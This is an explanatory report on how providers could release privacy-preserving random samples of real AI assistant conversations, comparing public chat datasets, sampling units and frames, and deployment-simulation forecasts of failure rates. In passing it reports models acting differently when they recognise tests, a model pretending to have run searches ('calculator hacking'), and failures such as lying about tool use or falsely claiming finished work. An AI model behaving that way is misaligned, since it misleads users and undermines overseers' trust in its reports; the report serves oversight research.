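# Designing privacy-preserving representative samples of real AI assistant use for public oversight

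## Why outsiders want samples of real conversations, and what they can see now

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use a large language model to answer what people type and, increasingly, to carry out tasks for them. The company that runs an assistant, called the provider, keeps logs of these conversations. Regulators, academics, journalists and safety organisations have reasons to want to know how assistants treat the public, but very few of them can see the logs. One possible remedy is a representative sample, a set of conversations chosen at random from the logs that is small enough to study and supports conclusions about the whole. But a sample could expose private information, because people tell assistants about their illnesses, their debts and their employers' business.

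Besides the visible chat between the user and the assistant, a log can include attached files, identifiers that tie the conversation to an account, and details such as the language, the model version and the number of turns (a turn is one message from either side). It can also include tool calls, the steps in which a model searches the web, runs code or edits a file. A single task by an AI agent may involve hundreds of tool calls, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. People who assess a model's honesty find that text useful, but outsiders generally cannot get it in raw form.

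### What real use adds to written tests

Providers test their models before release, mostly with prompts that somebody wrote or selected for the purpose. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) points out that such tests can only find problems the testers thought to look for. *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use* (Balayn, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a good score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, also reveals little about what people will actually ask a model to do.

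Tests also don't measure how often a failure occurs in real use, and the harm largely depends on that. Marsh (2026), in *We Need Google Trends for AI*, contrasts a prompt that always draws a harmful answer but that no real person would type with one that millions of people type and that draws a harmful answer one time in a hundred. The second matters far more. Even low failure rates matter at the current scale of use. ChatGPT users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If one reply in 100,000 went wrong at that volume, the failure would occur about 25,000 times a day.

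Models can also recognise many tests as tests, and may behave differently when they do. Williams and colleagues gave full records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate instance of the same model and asked it which came from evaluations. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from every type of traditional test as evaluations, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Most of the tests seem to have been recognisable from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Recognising a test does not necessarily change how a model behaves, but in tests of alignment (whether a model pursues what its developers and users intend) GPT-5.2 reasoned about the oversight process in 62 to 76 per cent of runs, against 0.12 per cent in real use.

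The same paper describes a habit that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI named this calculator hacking. Before looking at live results for a later model, GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast how often it would do this. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and counted the cases. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate in actual use was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most forecasts for the 20 categories were much closer, but only a measurement of real use could expose this one, the worst miss.

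Written tests are still needed for rare disasters. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

### Population, sample, error and bias

A claim about how often something happens in AI use should state which use it covers. That use is the target population, for example every conversation with one assistant in one month, and the sample is the part that somebody examines. A Stanford study, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), uses a random sample of 249,834 conversations from the consumer version of Claude.ai between 25 April and 9 May 2026. Its target population is therefore about two weeks of consumer chat. This excludes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the study cannot support claims about how that product behaves.

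The rate in a random sample will usually differ a little from the true rate by chance, and this difference is called sampling error. For a simple random sample of n conversations and a true rate p, its typical size (the standard error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). If a failure occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a sample of 100,000 has a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points. Such a sample will contain around 100 failures, and 19 out of 20 such samples will contain between roughly 80 and 120. Sampling four times as many conversations would halve the standard error.

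Bias is error in one direction that does not shrink as the analyst adds conversations. Before Anthropic shared the Claude.ai sample, it removed fewer than 5 per cent of the conversations because they broke its usage policies. That loss is tolerable in a study of how people divide work with an assistant, but it would make an estimate of how often people misuse Claude worthless, because the missing conversations are the ones to count. OpenAI's forecasting study covers only users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out temporary chats, business accounts and any conversation with an attached file. The study therefore describes its rates as most representative of the conversations that remain.

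Reading 100,000 conversations would take people too long, so analysts use a judge model, a language model that labels each conversation according to written instructions. In the OpenAI study, a version of GPT-5 labelled the final reply of each conversation for each kind of misbehaviour. Judge models make mistakes, and when failures are rare, even a few mistakes distort the result. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations contain a real failure, and that the judge flags all of them but also flags one in every 1,000 of the rest. That adds about 100 false alarms, so the reported failure rate is about double the true one.

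### What outsiders can see now

Company reports draw on by far the most data. OpenAI publishes Signals, a collection of dashboards and downloadable aggregate figures on ChatGPT use, and Anthropic has its Economic Index. Google followed in July 2026 with ATLAS, a study of 15 million anonymised conversations (Nordqvist, *What Google's new AI study tells us*, 2026). These publications describe real use, but they are mostly about work. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares studies by Anthropic (about 1 million conversations), Microsoft (about 200,000) and OpenAI (about 1 million). In all three, a language model sorted the conversations by the entries in O\*NET, a US government catalogue of occupations and their tasks. Google finds that fewer than 10 per cent of its conversations about non-routine cognitive work are attempts to automate a task from end to end. Such figures are useful to economists,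 but they don't show how often an assistant gave dangerous medical advice.

Developers' public reporting on use is also often imprecise. Balayn and colleagues, some of them at Microsoft, reviewed 111 public documents from the major developers. The documents described potential uses more often than actual ones and rarely covered where or when people use the systems. Many gave too little detail about their methods or made general statements that went beyond the data. Developers sometimes publish failure rates from live traffic, as OpenAI did in its study, but in that case the company chose the categories, wrote the judge model's instructions and published only aggregate rates.

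Anyone can read the conversations in public datasets. The best known is WildChat, a collection of chats that people agreed to make public in return for free use of a chatbot. Researchers can use such a collection to investigate any question they like and check the answer against the text. But the people in it are volunteers, and Anthropic thinks public datasets lean towards casual use. The conversations also tend to be short, with a median of two turns in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, according to *ThoughtTrace* (2026), while real use is moving towards long sessions of coding, research and planning.

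Outsiders can also ask companies for data directly. During the German state elections of 2024, Marsh and the research group AlgorithmWatch asked Microsoft, Google and OpenAI how often certain election terms occurred in prompts to their chatbots. They had no legal power to compel an answer. Microsoft supplied monthly counts for specific keywords, with some extra figures for the days around the votes. The counts rose from between 2,000 and 4,000 prompts per state in August to over 6,000 in September, the month of the elections. This established that voters were raising the subject with a chatbot, but the researchers could not see what the voters had asked or refine their request after seeing the first numbers.

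Closer access is very recent. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups run studies on its usage data without reading any conversations. In September its chief executive proposed embedded evaluators, who are outside staff with access like an employee's (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). By November the company had begun working with some.

### Why providers hold conversations back

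Tamkin and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, list four obstacles to analysing and sharing usage data. Users confide sensitive personal and business information. Reading conversations is repetitive and sometimes distressing work for human reviewers. Competitors could learn about a provider's customers from usage data. And there are millions of messages a day, too many for any human team to read.

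Privacy is the strongest of these reasons. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) say it is why OpenAI and its peers usually cannot share conversations with outside evaluators. They acknowledge that the most informative evidence about the leading models therefore often stays with the companies that built them. Volume is a much weaker reason. It rules out reading every conversation, but auditors don't need to do that if a sample is enough. Software can also read conversations cheaply. Clio, an Anthropic system which Tamkin and colleagues describe, groups conversations and summarizes each group, and a 2024 run over 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81. This method also spares human reviewers most of the distressing material.

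Concerns about competition are harder for outsiders to assess, because only the provider knows what its rivals could learn. A breakdown of customers by industry would plainly help a rival, much more than the rate of one type of failure would. These concerns also extend to what evaluators may publish. In October 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought a large say over such publications because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, though it reserves the right to review and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it usually removes secret details and does not want to approve whole reports.

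A further reason came up in the Anthropic pilot. Some conversations show how users got around the model's safeguards, and a published description could serve as instructions. Anthropic altered or removed the affected categories, which made up less than 5 per cent of each study, and told the researchers which ones and why.

Critics answer that, whatever the reasons, the public gets only what the companies choose to release. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral researcher who co-leads the AI Observatory, a platform that pools seven public datasets: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point about his own industry's safety reports, writing in a line Marsh quotes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Even a provider acting in good faith can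 publish only accurate figures and still leave a false impression through its choice of month, product or category, and readers who have only the figures cannot detect it.

### Three demands on a release

A release meant for public oversight must meet three requirements. It must represent real use, so that rates in the sample match those in the target population within a stated margin of error. It must protect the people in the conversations, including those whom users mention, who never consented. And outsiders must be able to check how the provider drew the sample and whether it labeled the conversations correctly.

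These demands conflict. Suppose a provider draws 100,000 conversations at random, and its judge model finds 40 in which the assistant gave unsafe advice about medicines. In one of the 40, a woman mentions her rare illness, her daily dose and her job as the only vet in a named village. If the provider publishes the conversation unchanged, her neighbours will know who she is. If it deletes the conversation, the count falls to 39, and the same rule will remove other detailed medical conversations, where this failure tends to occur, so the published rate will be too low. Changing the illness and the dose would protect her, but a doctor reading the new version could no longer tell whether the original advice was unsafe. The researchers in the Anthropic pilot faced a similar problem. They saw only categories and percentages, and Anthropic acknowledges that labelling errors are hard to catch when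 no one can read the underlying conversations.

A provider can choose among several forms of release, and each gives up something different:

- Transcripts: the sampled conversations, word for word.
- Altered transcripts: the same conversations after the provider has removed or rewritten identifying details.
- Synthetic conversations: invented ones that a model writes to resemble the real ones as a group.
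- Summaries: machine-written descriptions of groups of similar conversations, usually with the size of each group.
- Noisy counts: totals with small random amounts added, often under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result.
- Controlled access: approved outsiders query or inspect the data, which stays with the provider.

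## What existing public chat datasets contain and how well they predict deployed behaviour

Outsiders who cannot see a provider's logs can still study conversations that users agreed to release or made public themselves. There are several datasets of such conversations, and the largest contain millions. But none is a probability sample, in which every conversation in the target population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The users volunteered, often while doing a particular task, such as comparing models, so a failure can be much more or less common in the dataset than in ordinary use. The likely size of that gap depends on how each dataset was collected.

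### WildChat and its enlargement

WildChat's volunteers used a free chatbot that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built on OpenAI's models and hosted on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. The first version of the dataset holds 1,039,785 conversations from 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). GPT-3.5, now a very old model, accounts for 76 per cent of the use and GPT-4 for the rest, according to *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation* (2026).

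Each record includes the full text, the time, the model, the language, the user's country and state, and a hashed IP address (a code computed from the user's network address). Researchers can therefore select one country's users, as *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) did with 37,845 conversations. But the address doesn't reliably identify a person, because people in an office can share one and a phone can use several. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a cleaned version of the enlarged dataset, with 2.52 million conversations from 1.83 million addresses, or about 1.4 per address. Karnam et al. (2026) object that WildChat offers only snapshots of people's behaviour, without their full histories. A researcher could not use it to study how an assistant responds to one person's worsening depression over several months.

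Many of the conversations also involve fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica, in more than a third of over 500,000 English conversations. Heavy users wrote much of this material, and one asked for variations on the same time-travel story in more than 30 conversations. An earlier Washington Post analysis, relayed by Willison (2024), classified 21 per cent of a random sample of 458 WildChat queries as creative writing and role-play, 18 per cent as homework and 7 per cent as coding. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between 21 per cent and a third, since the standard error is about two percentage points. Gupta and colleagues probably used a wider definition, as they counted any conversation that involved some fiction.

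An enlarged release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to 31 July 2025. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the public version contains 3.20 million conversations, after the maintainers removed another 1.54 million, about a third of the total, that they had flagged as toxic. Anyone using the public version to estimate the rate of harmful replies would therefore miss many of the conversations where such replies are most likely.

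Much of what remains is repetitive. The same paper removed exact duplicates, conversations already in the first release and those not in English, leaving 1,016,665 conversations. A filter for repeated sequences of seven words then cut these to 247,830. Some of the repetition comes from people using software to send prompts to the free chatbot. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* describes large numbers of prompts built on identical templates, for tasks such as translation or picking out names in a text, and therefore ends its main analysis at September 2024. The enlargement thus adds far fewer recent human conversations than its size and dates suggest.

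### Sites for comparing models

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains one million conversations with 25 models. About 210,000 people produced them between April and August 2023, on a demonstration page for an open model called Vicuna and on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of different models. These visitors were often testing the models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, with hostile and sexually explicit prompts concentrated near the start. A failure that mostly follows provocation will therefore look more common in this dataset than it is among people who want help with everyday tasks. A newer release, Arena Human Preference 140K, also comes from people comparing models. It covers April to July 2025 and adds the visitors' votes, according to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions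 and User Modeling* (2026).

The French government opened a similar site, compar:IA, to the public in October 2024. Visitors tick a consent box, type any request and read replies from two unnamed models side by side. The site reveals the models' names after visitors give an opinion (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). By 7 February 2026 it had gathered over 600,000 prompts, 89 per cent of them in French, compared with about 1.5 per cent of LMSYS-Chat-1M.

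The main skew in compar:IA is towards education. Schools and universities use the site widely, and science and education together make up about 32 per cent of the topic labels. The skew will probably grow, because Pix, a national platform for digital skills, has built compar:IA into a course that more than 1.5 million students were due to take in 2026.

The team's privacy filter adds another skew. A language model checks every conversation for personal information, and the team withholds the whole conversation from the open dataset if it finds any. This removes about 5 per cent of conversations. Termignon and colleagues preferred this to masking individual words, which can miss details or distort the meaning. But it removes the conversations in which people revealed most about themselves, where an assistant's mistakes may matter most.

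### Links that users shared

Most assistants let users share a conversation through a public web link. ShareGPT, an early collection of shared ChatGPT conversations, contains about 94,000. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) assembled a larger collection by searching the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, for the address patterns of shared conversations. It contains 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, dated from April 2023 to October 2025. Of these, 102,740 are from ChatGPT and only 946 are from Claude.

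ShareChat preserves things that other collections lose, including source links, code files and, for Claude, the reasoning text that the website displayed. Its conversations are also longer, averaging 4.62 exchanges (a prompt and its reply) compared with 2.02 in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Yan and colleagues argue that shared links give a truer picture than WildChat, because people who know that researchers will read their messages may behave differently, while people who share a link decide to do so only after the conversation has ended. This is a fair point about behaviour during the conversation, but the decision to share is itself a strong filter. People are more likely to publish a clever answer or a funny mistake than a discussion of their debts. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9 per cent of user messages in ShareChat, against 6.05 per cent in WildChat, which is consistent with such a filter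 but doesn't prove it, since the two collections also differ in other ways. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) warns that its own comparisons between ShareChat and WildChat mix the effects of collection method, geography and model version.

A newer project, *sharetrawl*, extends ShareChat with weekly updates and keeps toxic output. In September 2026 it held 244,484 shared conversations from nine platforms. It is more current than the other datasets, but selection bias remains because it too depends on what people chose to share.

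### Histories that people donate or sell

Researchers can also ask people to share their existing chat histories with an assistant. This is called data donation, and some companies pay for it. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) uses the histories of 2,626 people in the United States whom the data company Measure Protocol recruited and paid. These contain over 1.1 million prompts from July to October 2025, or about 420 per person, so they show how someone uses an assistant over time. Almost all conversations in the study are with ChatGPT. Only the research team can read the text, so others cannot check how the team labelled it.

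Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is much larger, covering 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from 65,689 American adults over the twelve months to June 2026. The project publishes only totals, and a language model assigned the subjects by reading the user's side of each conversation. The totals therefore show what people ask about, but not how often ChatGPT answers badly.

Very little data exists for companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 553 transcripts donated by Replika and Character.AI users. After they removed very short conversations and role-play unconnected to the user's own life, 145 remained. A few very long conversations dominate the Replika data, where the mean length is 564 turns and the median is 30. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that donors chose what to share.

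The measured share of conversations about health can depend heavily on where the data come from. Health is the largest subject in the Rutgers panel, at one conversation in ten, and accounts for about a tenth of the segments into which Wang and colleagues divided their histories. In compar:IA it accounts for 3.2 per cent of the topic labels. Differences in countries and categories may explain part of the gap, but it is also plausible that people ask about their symptoms in the assistant they use every day, and seldom on a government website for comparing models.

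| Collection | Period | Size | Who is in it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | April 2023 to May 2024 | 1.04 million conversations | Users of a free chatbot | Much fiction, old models |
| WildChat-4.8M, public version | April 2023 to July 2025 | 3.20 million conversations | Users of the same chatbot | Templated prompts; toxic chats removed |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 1 million conversations | About 210,000 people trying out models | Many provocative prompts |
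| ShareChat | April 2023 to October 2025 | 142,808 conversations | People who shared links | Only chats that users chose to show |
| compar:IA | Since October 2024 | Over 600,000 prompts | Mostly French speakers | Much educational use |
| Measure Protocol histories | July to October 2025 | 1.1 million prompts | 2,626 paid US users | Text not public |
| *State of the Prompt* | July 2025 to June 2026 | 3.4 million conversations | 65,689 US adults | Only totals public |

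### Pooling the datasets

According to Guo, the AI Observatory's seven datasets contain 24,521 conversations, with 85,633 exchanges from 5,000 people who used 52 models between 2023 and 2025. Shayne Longpre, who led the research with Reuel, argues that no single company's report is enough to understand how people use AI. Pooling the datasets helps because researchers can then apply the same categories to assistants from competing companies.

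Pooling helps much less with measuring failures. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a collection of this size should contain about 25 cases, which is enough for a rough estimate. If it occurs in one in 100,000, the collection would most likely contain none. The collection also covers 52 models, with fewer than 500 conversations per model on average. Pooling doesn't remove selection bias either, because all seven groups of users are volunteers.

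Even so, researchers can use public datasets to answer questions that providers do not address. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that between 3.3 and 3.9 per cent of conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M were political. The company reports it used for comparison included no estimate of this share.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The replies in a public dataset come from whichever model the user was talking to, often one that has since disappeared. They reveal little about a model released last month. Researchers can get round this with deployment simulation, the technique behind OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4. It works in four steps:

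1. Take a real conversation and cut it off just before the assistant's last reply.
2. Give the remaining text to the model under test, which writes a new reply.
3. Have a judge model read the new reply and decide whether it contains a particular failure.
4. Repeat this for many conversations, and divide the number of failures by the number of replies.

The prompts come from real people, so the model is less likely to recognise that it is being tested. But the method only partly recreates a deployment. In a long conversation, the old model wrote all the earlier replies, and the user was reacting to those, so a failure that builds up over several of the new model's own replies may not appear. The result also depends heavily on which conversations the researcher starts with. OpenAI normally starts with its own recent ones, which outsiders do not have.

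In June 2026 Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat could take their place. They drew about 100,000 conversations at random from the first WildChat release and had five OpenAI models write new final replies: o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A judge based on GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as help with violence or self-harm. The other eight concerned misalignment, such as inventing facts, hiding uncertainty or falsely claiming to have finished work.

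The researchers then compared these forecast rates with OpenAI's estimates of how often the same failures occurred in real use. They treated those estimates, which came from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model, as the true rates. In a sample of 100,000 replies, one failure is a rate of 0.001 per cent. If the true rate is 0.003 per cent, such a sample would contain three failures on average, with about a 5 per cent chance (e⁻³) of containing none, and much rarer failures would often be missed.

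### How close the forecasts came

For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average. Across all the models, 95 per cent of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. If the WildChat forecast for a failure is 30 in 100,000 conversations, a typical error would put the true figure near 10 or 90, and the 95 per cent range runs from about 3 to 330. That is precise enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to show whether a failure's rate had doubled since the previous model.

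The correlation between the WildChat and production rates was 0.65 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Squaring this shows that the WildChat rates account for about 42 per cent of the variation in the production rates. The most common failures are some 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest, so part of the correlation comes from the broad difference between common and rare kinds of failure.

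Ranking models on the same failure is harder. Sheahan and Carroll ranked them separately for each of 18 categories and found an average rank correlation of 0.57, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. WildChat also exposed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, even though nobody writing prompts in 2023 could have had that habit in mind. This is good evidence that old conversations can reveal faults specific to a new model.

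Forecasts based on WildChat had errors 1.86 times as large as those OpenAI obtained by replaying its own conversations, so only part of the error came from using WildChat. Chance adds to the error for the rarest failures. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, 200,000 production conversations would contain about two cases on average, but could easily contain none or four.

Sheahan and Carroll associate six of the categories most with agents, including lying about tools and promising to work in the background. Forecast errors in those six were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. The averaging method probably explains how this is compatible with an average error of about three. A few enormous misses raise an ordinary mean much more than a mean taken on a logarithmic scale. If three forecasts are wrong by a factor of 2 and a fourth by a factor of 1,000, the logarithmic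 mean is about 9 and the ordinary mean about 250. With 19 categories and five models, there were at most 95 forecasts, so a handful of huge misses could produce both results.

WildChat's contents explain the weakness. About 67 per cent of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. The dataset contains almost no tool use or long tasks. The test used production data from ChatGPT and did not measure how well WildChat predicts behaviour in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has far more agentic conversations.

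### Whether outsiders could use the method

Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading with the model's reasoning hidden from the judge, as it would be from most outsiders. The average error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because it is hard to tell that a model is concealing uncertainty without seeing its reasoning.

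Sheahan and Carroll also ran a version that needs no private data. They sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll give two possible reasons but do not know which is right. The WildChat test may measure a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as giving in to users too easily, in which case neither ranking is strong evidence about rare disasters.

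They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Switching to a judge based on o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. A judge from a different company would have been a better check.

### How much weight the test can bear

Anyone can download WildChat and repeat the first half of the comparison in some form, but nobody outside OpenAI can recalculate the production rates, so readers have to trust those rates as the ground truth. Sheahan and Carroll's account has some credibility because they report the poor agentic results prominently and ask providers to validate other open datasets in the same way.

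Using the same judge for both sets of replies makes the comparison fair, but it can also make the agreement look better than it is. Suppose a failure really occurs twice in 100,000 WildChat replies and ten times in 100,000 production replies, and the judge wrongly flags another 20 in each. The reported rates would be 22 and 30, which look close even though the true rates differ by a factor of five. The test shows that WildChat can roughly reproduce the failure rates that OpenAI's judge reports in production, but only people who read the conversations can check whether the judge is right.

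The production rates may also miss some real use. OpenAI's forecasting study left out business accounts, among others. If the production rates have the same gaps, an estimate that matches them could still be wrong for the users left out.

In the main test, OpenAI ran the WildChat conversations through the same safeguards that surround its models in ChatGPT. Outside evaluators who use a model through its API may get a version without some of those safeguards. Their forecasts could therefore be off by more than a factor of three, and they would have no production rate to check them against.

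For the same reason, outsiders cannot correct WildChat's errors on their own. If they knew it understated the rate of one failure by a factor of five, they could multiply by five, but only a provider can measure that factor. The factor would also need regular updating. The conversations in this test ended in May 2024, and Sheahan and Carroll found the forecasts least reliable where use has changed most since then.

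## Choosing the question, the unit and the sampling frame

A provider can draw a random sample from its own logs, which avoids the reliance on volunteers that limits the public datasets. It must first decide what to measure, what counts as one item, and which records belong in the sampling frame, the list of records eligible for selection. These decisions can distort a published failure rate far more than random sampling error.

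### From a question to a quantity

"How often does the assistant give unsafe advice about medicines?" has several correct answers. The earlier example had 40 cases in 100,000 conversations. If 2,000 of those conversations were about medicines, the failure rate is 0.04 per cent of all conversations but 2 per cent of those about medicines. A health regulator deciding whether the assistant should answer such questions needs the 2 per cent figure. Someone estimating the total harm needs the 0.04 per cent figure, multiplied by the number of conversations in the month.

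The regulator might instead ask how many people received unsafe advice. A sample of conversations alone is not enough to answer that, because the 40 conversations could belong to 40 people or to five. The audit question therefore has to come first. It determines the quantity to estimate (the estimand), including what goes in the denominator, and that quantity largely determines what the provider should sample.

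### Messages, conversations and users

A log of ten conversations might contain nine with 2 messages each and one with 82, for 100 messages in all. The long conversation is 10 per cent of the conversations and 82 per cent of the messages. Half the messages are replies from the assistant, 41 of them in the long conversation. If one of those 41 replies contains a mistake and no other reply does, 10 per cent of conversations contain a mistake, but only 2 per cent of replies do. If 20 of the 41 contain mistakes, the share of conversations is still 10 per cent, but the share of replies rises to 40 per cent.

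The sampling method matters in the same way. If the provider draws messages at random with equal probability, 82 per cent of draws land in the long conversation. If it first draws a conversation and then one message from it, each message in the chosen conversation has a 1 in 20 chance of being drawn if the conversation is short, and 1 in 820 if it is the long one. Suppose half of the long conversation is role-play and the rest of the log contains none. Role-play would then make up, on average, 41 per cent of the sample under the first method and 5 per cent under the second.

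OpenAI has used both methods. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled conversations and then picked a message from each. For Signals, the company samples directly from all messages. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* acknowledges that this change causes some variation in the reported shares. Both methods are valid, and an analyst who knows each conversation's length can convert one result into the other.

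But outsiders first have to know which method the provider used, and published descriptions are often unclear. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes the 2025 study as an analysis of 1.5 million conversations, while a passage quoted in *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025) describes the data as a random selection of messages. OpenAI's methodology page for Signals refers to 100,000 conversations a month, but the accompanying data dictionary refers to 100,000 messages. Microsoft's study of its workplace assistant, *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is similarly ambiguous, because it describes sampling at random from all prompts but also classifying one prompt per conversation.

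Counting users changes the results again, because a few people account for a lot of use. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) compares its own participants with 300 heavy users of WildChat. Those 300 were about one in 8,800 of WildChat's users, but they produced 2.6 per cent of its conversations, or about 418 each, compared with an average of 1.8 across all users. A failure rate per conversation is therefore a poor guide to how likely a particular person is to meet a failure. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 1,000, independently each time, a person with two conversations has a 0.2 per cent chance of meeting it, and a person with 418 has a 34 per cent chance.

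The provider also has to decide what counts as one user. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* could identify WildChat users only by hashed network address. It tried to remove shared networks by dropping any address linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses but 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. Some of these addresses may have belonged to single heavy users. For Microsoft's Bing Copilot, the paper had account logins and cookies, which identify people much more reliably. But a family can share a login, and one person may have separate work and private accounts.

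### Agents, memory and attachments

An agent's work is harder to divide into units than a chatbot conversation, which has a fairly clear beginning and end. If a coding agent takes 300 steps per task and one step in 10,000 does some damage, about 3 per cent of tasks will contain a damaging step. Reviewers usually need the whole task record, because whether deleting a folder was a mistake, for example, depends on what the user asked for and what the agent had already found.

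Providers do not always have that record in one piece. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) includes requests that developers' software sends to Gemini through its API. These requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the researchers treated each request and its response as one unit. An agent that sends 300 requests would appear as 300 separate records, and a judge reading them one at a time could easily miss a failure that developed over the whole task.

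Many assistants carry information from one conversation into the next. If a user mentions kidney disease in March and asks about painkillers in June, the June advice may look harmless to a reviewer who cannot see what the assistant remembered. The record of the June conversation should therefore include whatever the assistant retrieved from memory. Other failures only show up across several sessions. A person in distress might open a new chat every night for two weeks and receive 14 replies that are each acceptable, though none suggests talking to anybody else. To detect this, the provider would have to sample users and look at a month of their conversations, which also makes those users much easier to identify.

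Attachments are often missing, as in OpenAI's forecasting study. Google left attached files out of the ATLAS conversations, so a judge could see a request to summarise a contract and the resulting summary, but could not check it against the contract.

The judge may also receive only part of a long conversation. For Signals, OpenAI gives its classifier up to ten earlier messages as context and cuts each message at 5,000 characters. At the end of an 82-message conversation, the classifier would receive none of the first 70 messages. Ten earlier messages are probably enough to label a topic, but not to detect that the assistant had forgotten a warning the user gave at the start. The classifier also labels the user's message and not the assistant's reply, so its labels would not give failure rates even if the sample were perfect.

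### The frames providers have used

The main provider studies differ in period, unit and exclusions. The table includes the Claude.ai sample that Anthropic drew for the Stanford study of human-AI collaboration.

| Study | Period | Sampled unit | Size | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues, ChatGPT | May 2024 to June 2025 | One message from each sampled conversation | Over 1 million conversations | Business and education accounts, under-18s, logged-out users |
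| OpenAI, Signals | July 2024 to September 2026 | Message | 100,000 a month | Enterprise accounts, Codex, training opt-outs, under-18s, deleted chats, banned or deactivated accounts |
| Anthropic's sample for Stanford | 25 April to 9 May 2026 | Conversation | 249,834 | Claude Code, conversations that broke usage policies |
| Iscenko and colleagues, ATLAS | 6 to 19 April 2026 | Conversation, or single API request | 14,653,926 | Attachments, very short queries, prompts without a reply, paid API use |
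| Counts and colleagues, M365 Copilot Chat | 14 to 22 February 2026 | Prompt for intent, conversation for work activity | 175,274 prompts and 105,000 conversations | Educational institutions, data under Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, use inside documents and emails |

The period and the first two exclusions for Signals come from OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which describes version 3.0, published in October. The monthly sample size and the remaining exclusions come from the methodology for the first version, which ran to December 2025.

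Differences in sampling frame have large effects on the results. Counts and colleagues estimate that between 82 and 89 per cent of M365 Copilot Chat use is for work, compared with 27 per cent for ChatGPT. Each figure applies only to its own frame, so neither is the share of all AI use that is for work. ATLAS combines three very different services: the Gemini app, Google Search's AI Mode and the API. Google drew about 5 million interactions from each and weighted them to match each service's actual volume.

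### What each exclusion could hide

Most of these exclusions are reasonable because the studies aimed to describe what people use AI for. They become a problem when someone uses the same frame to measure failures.

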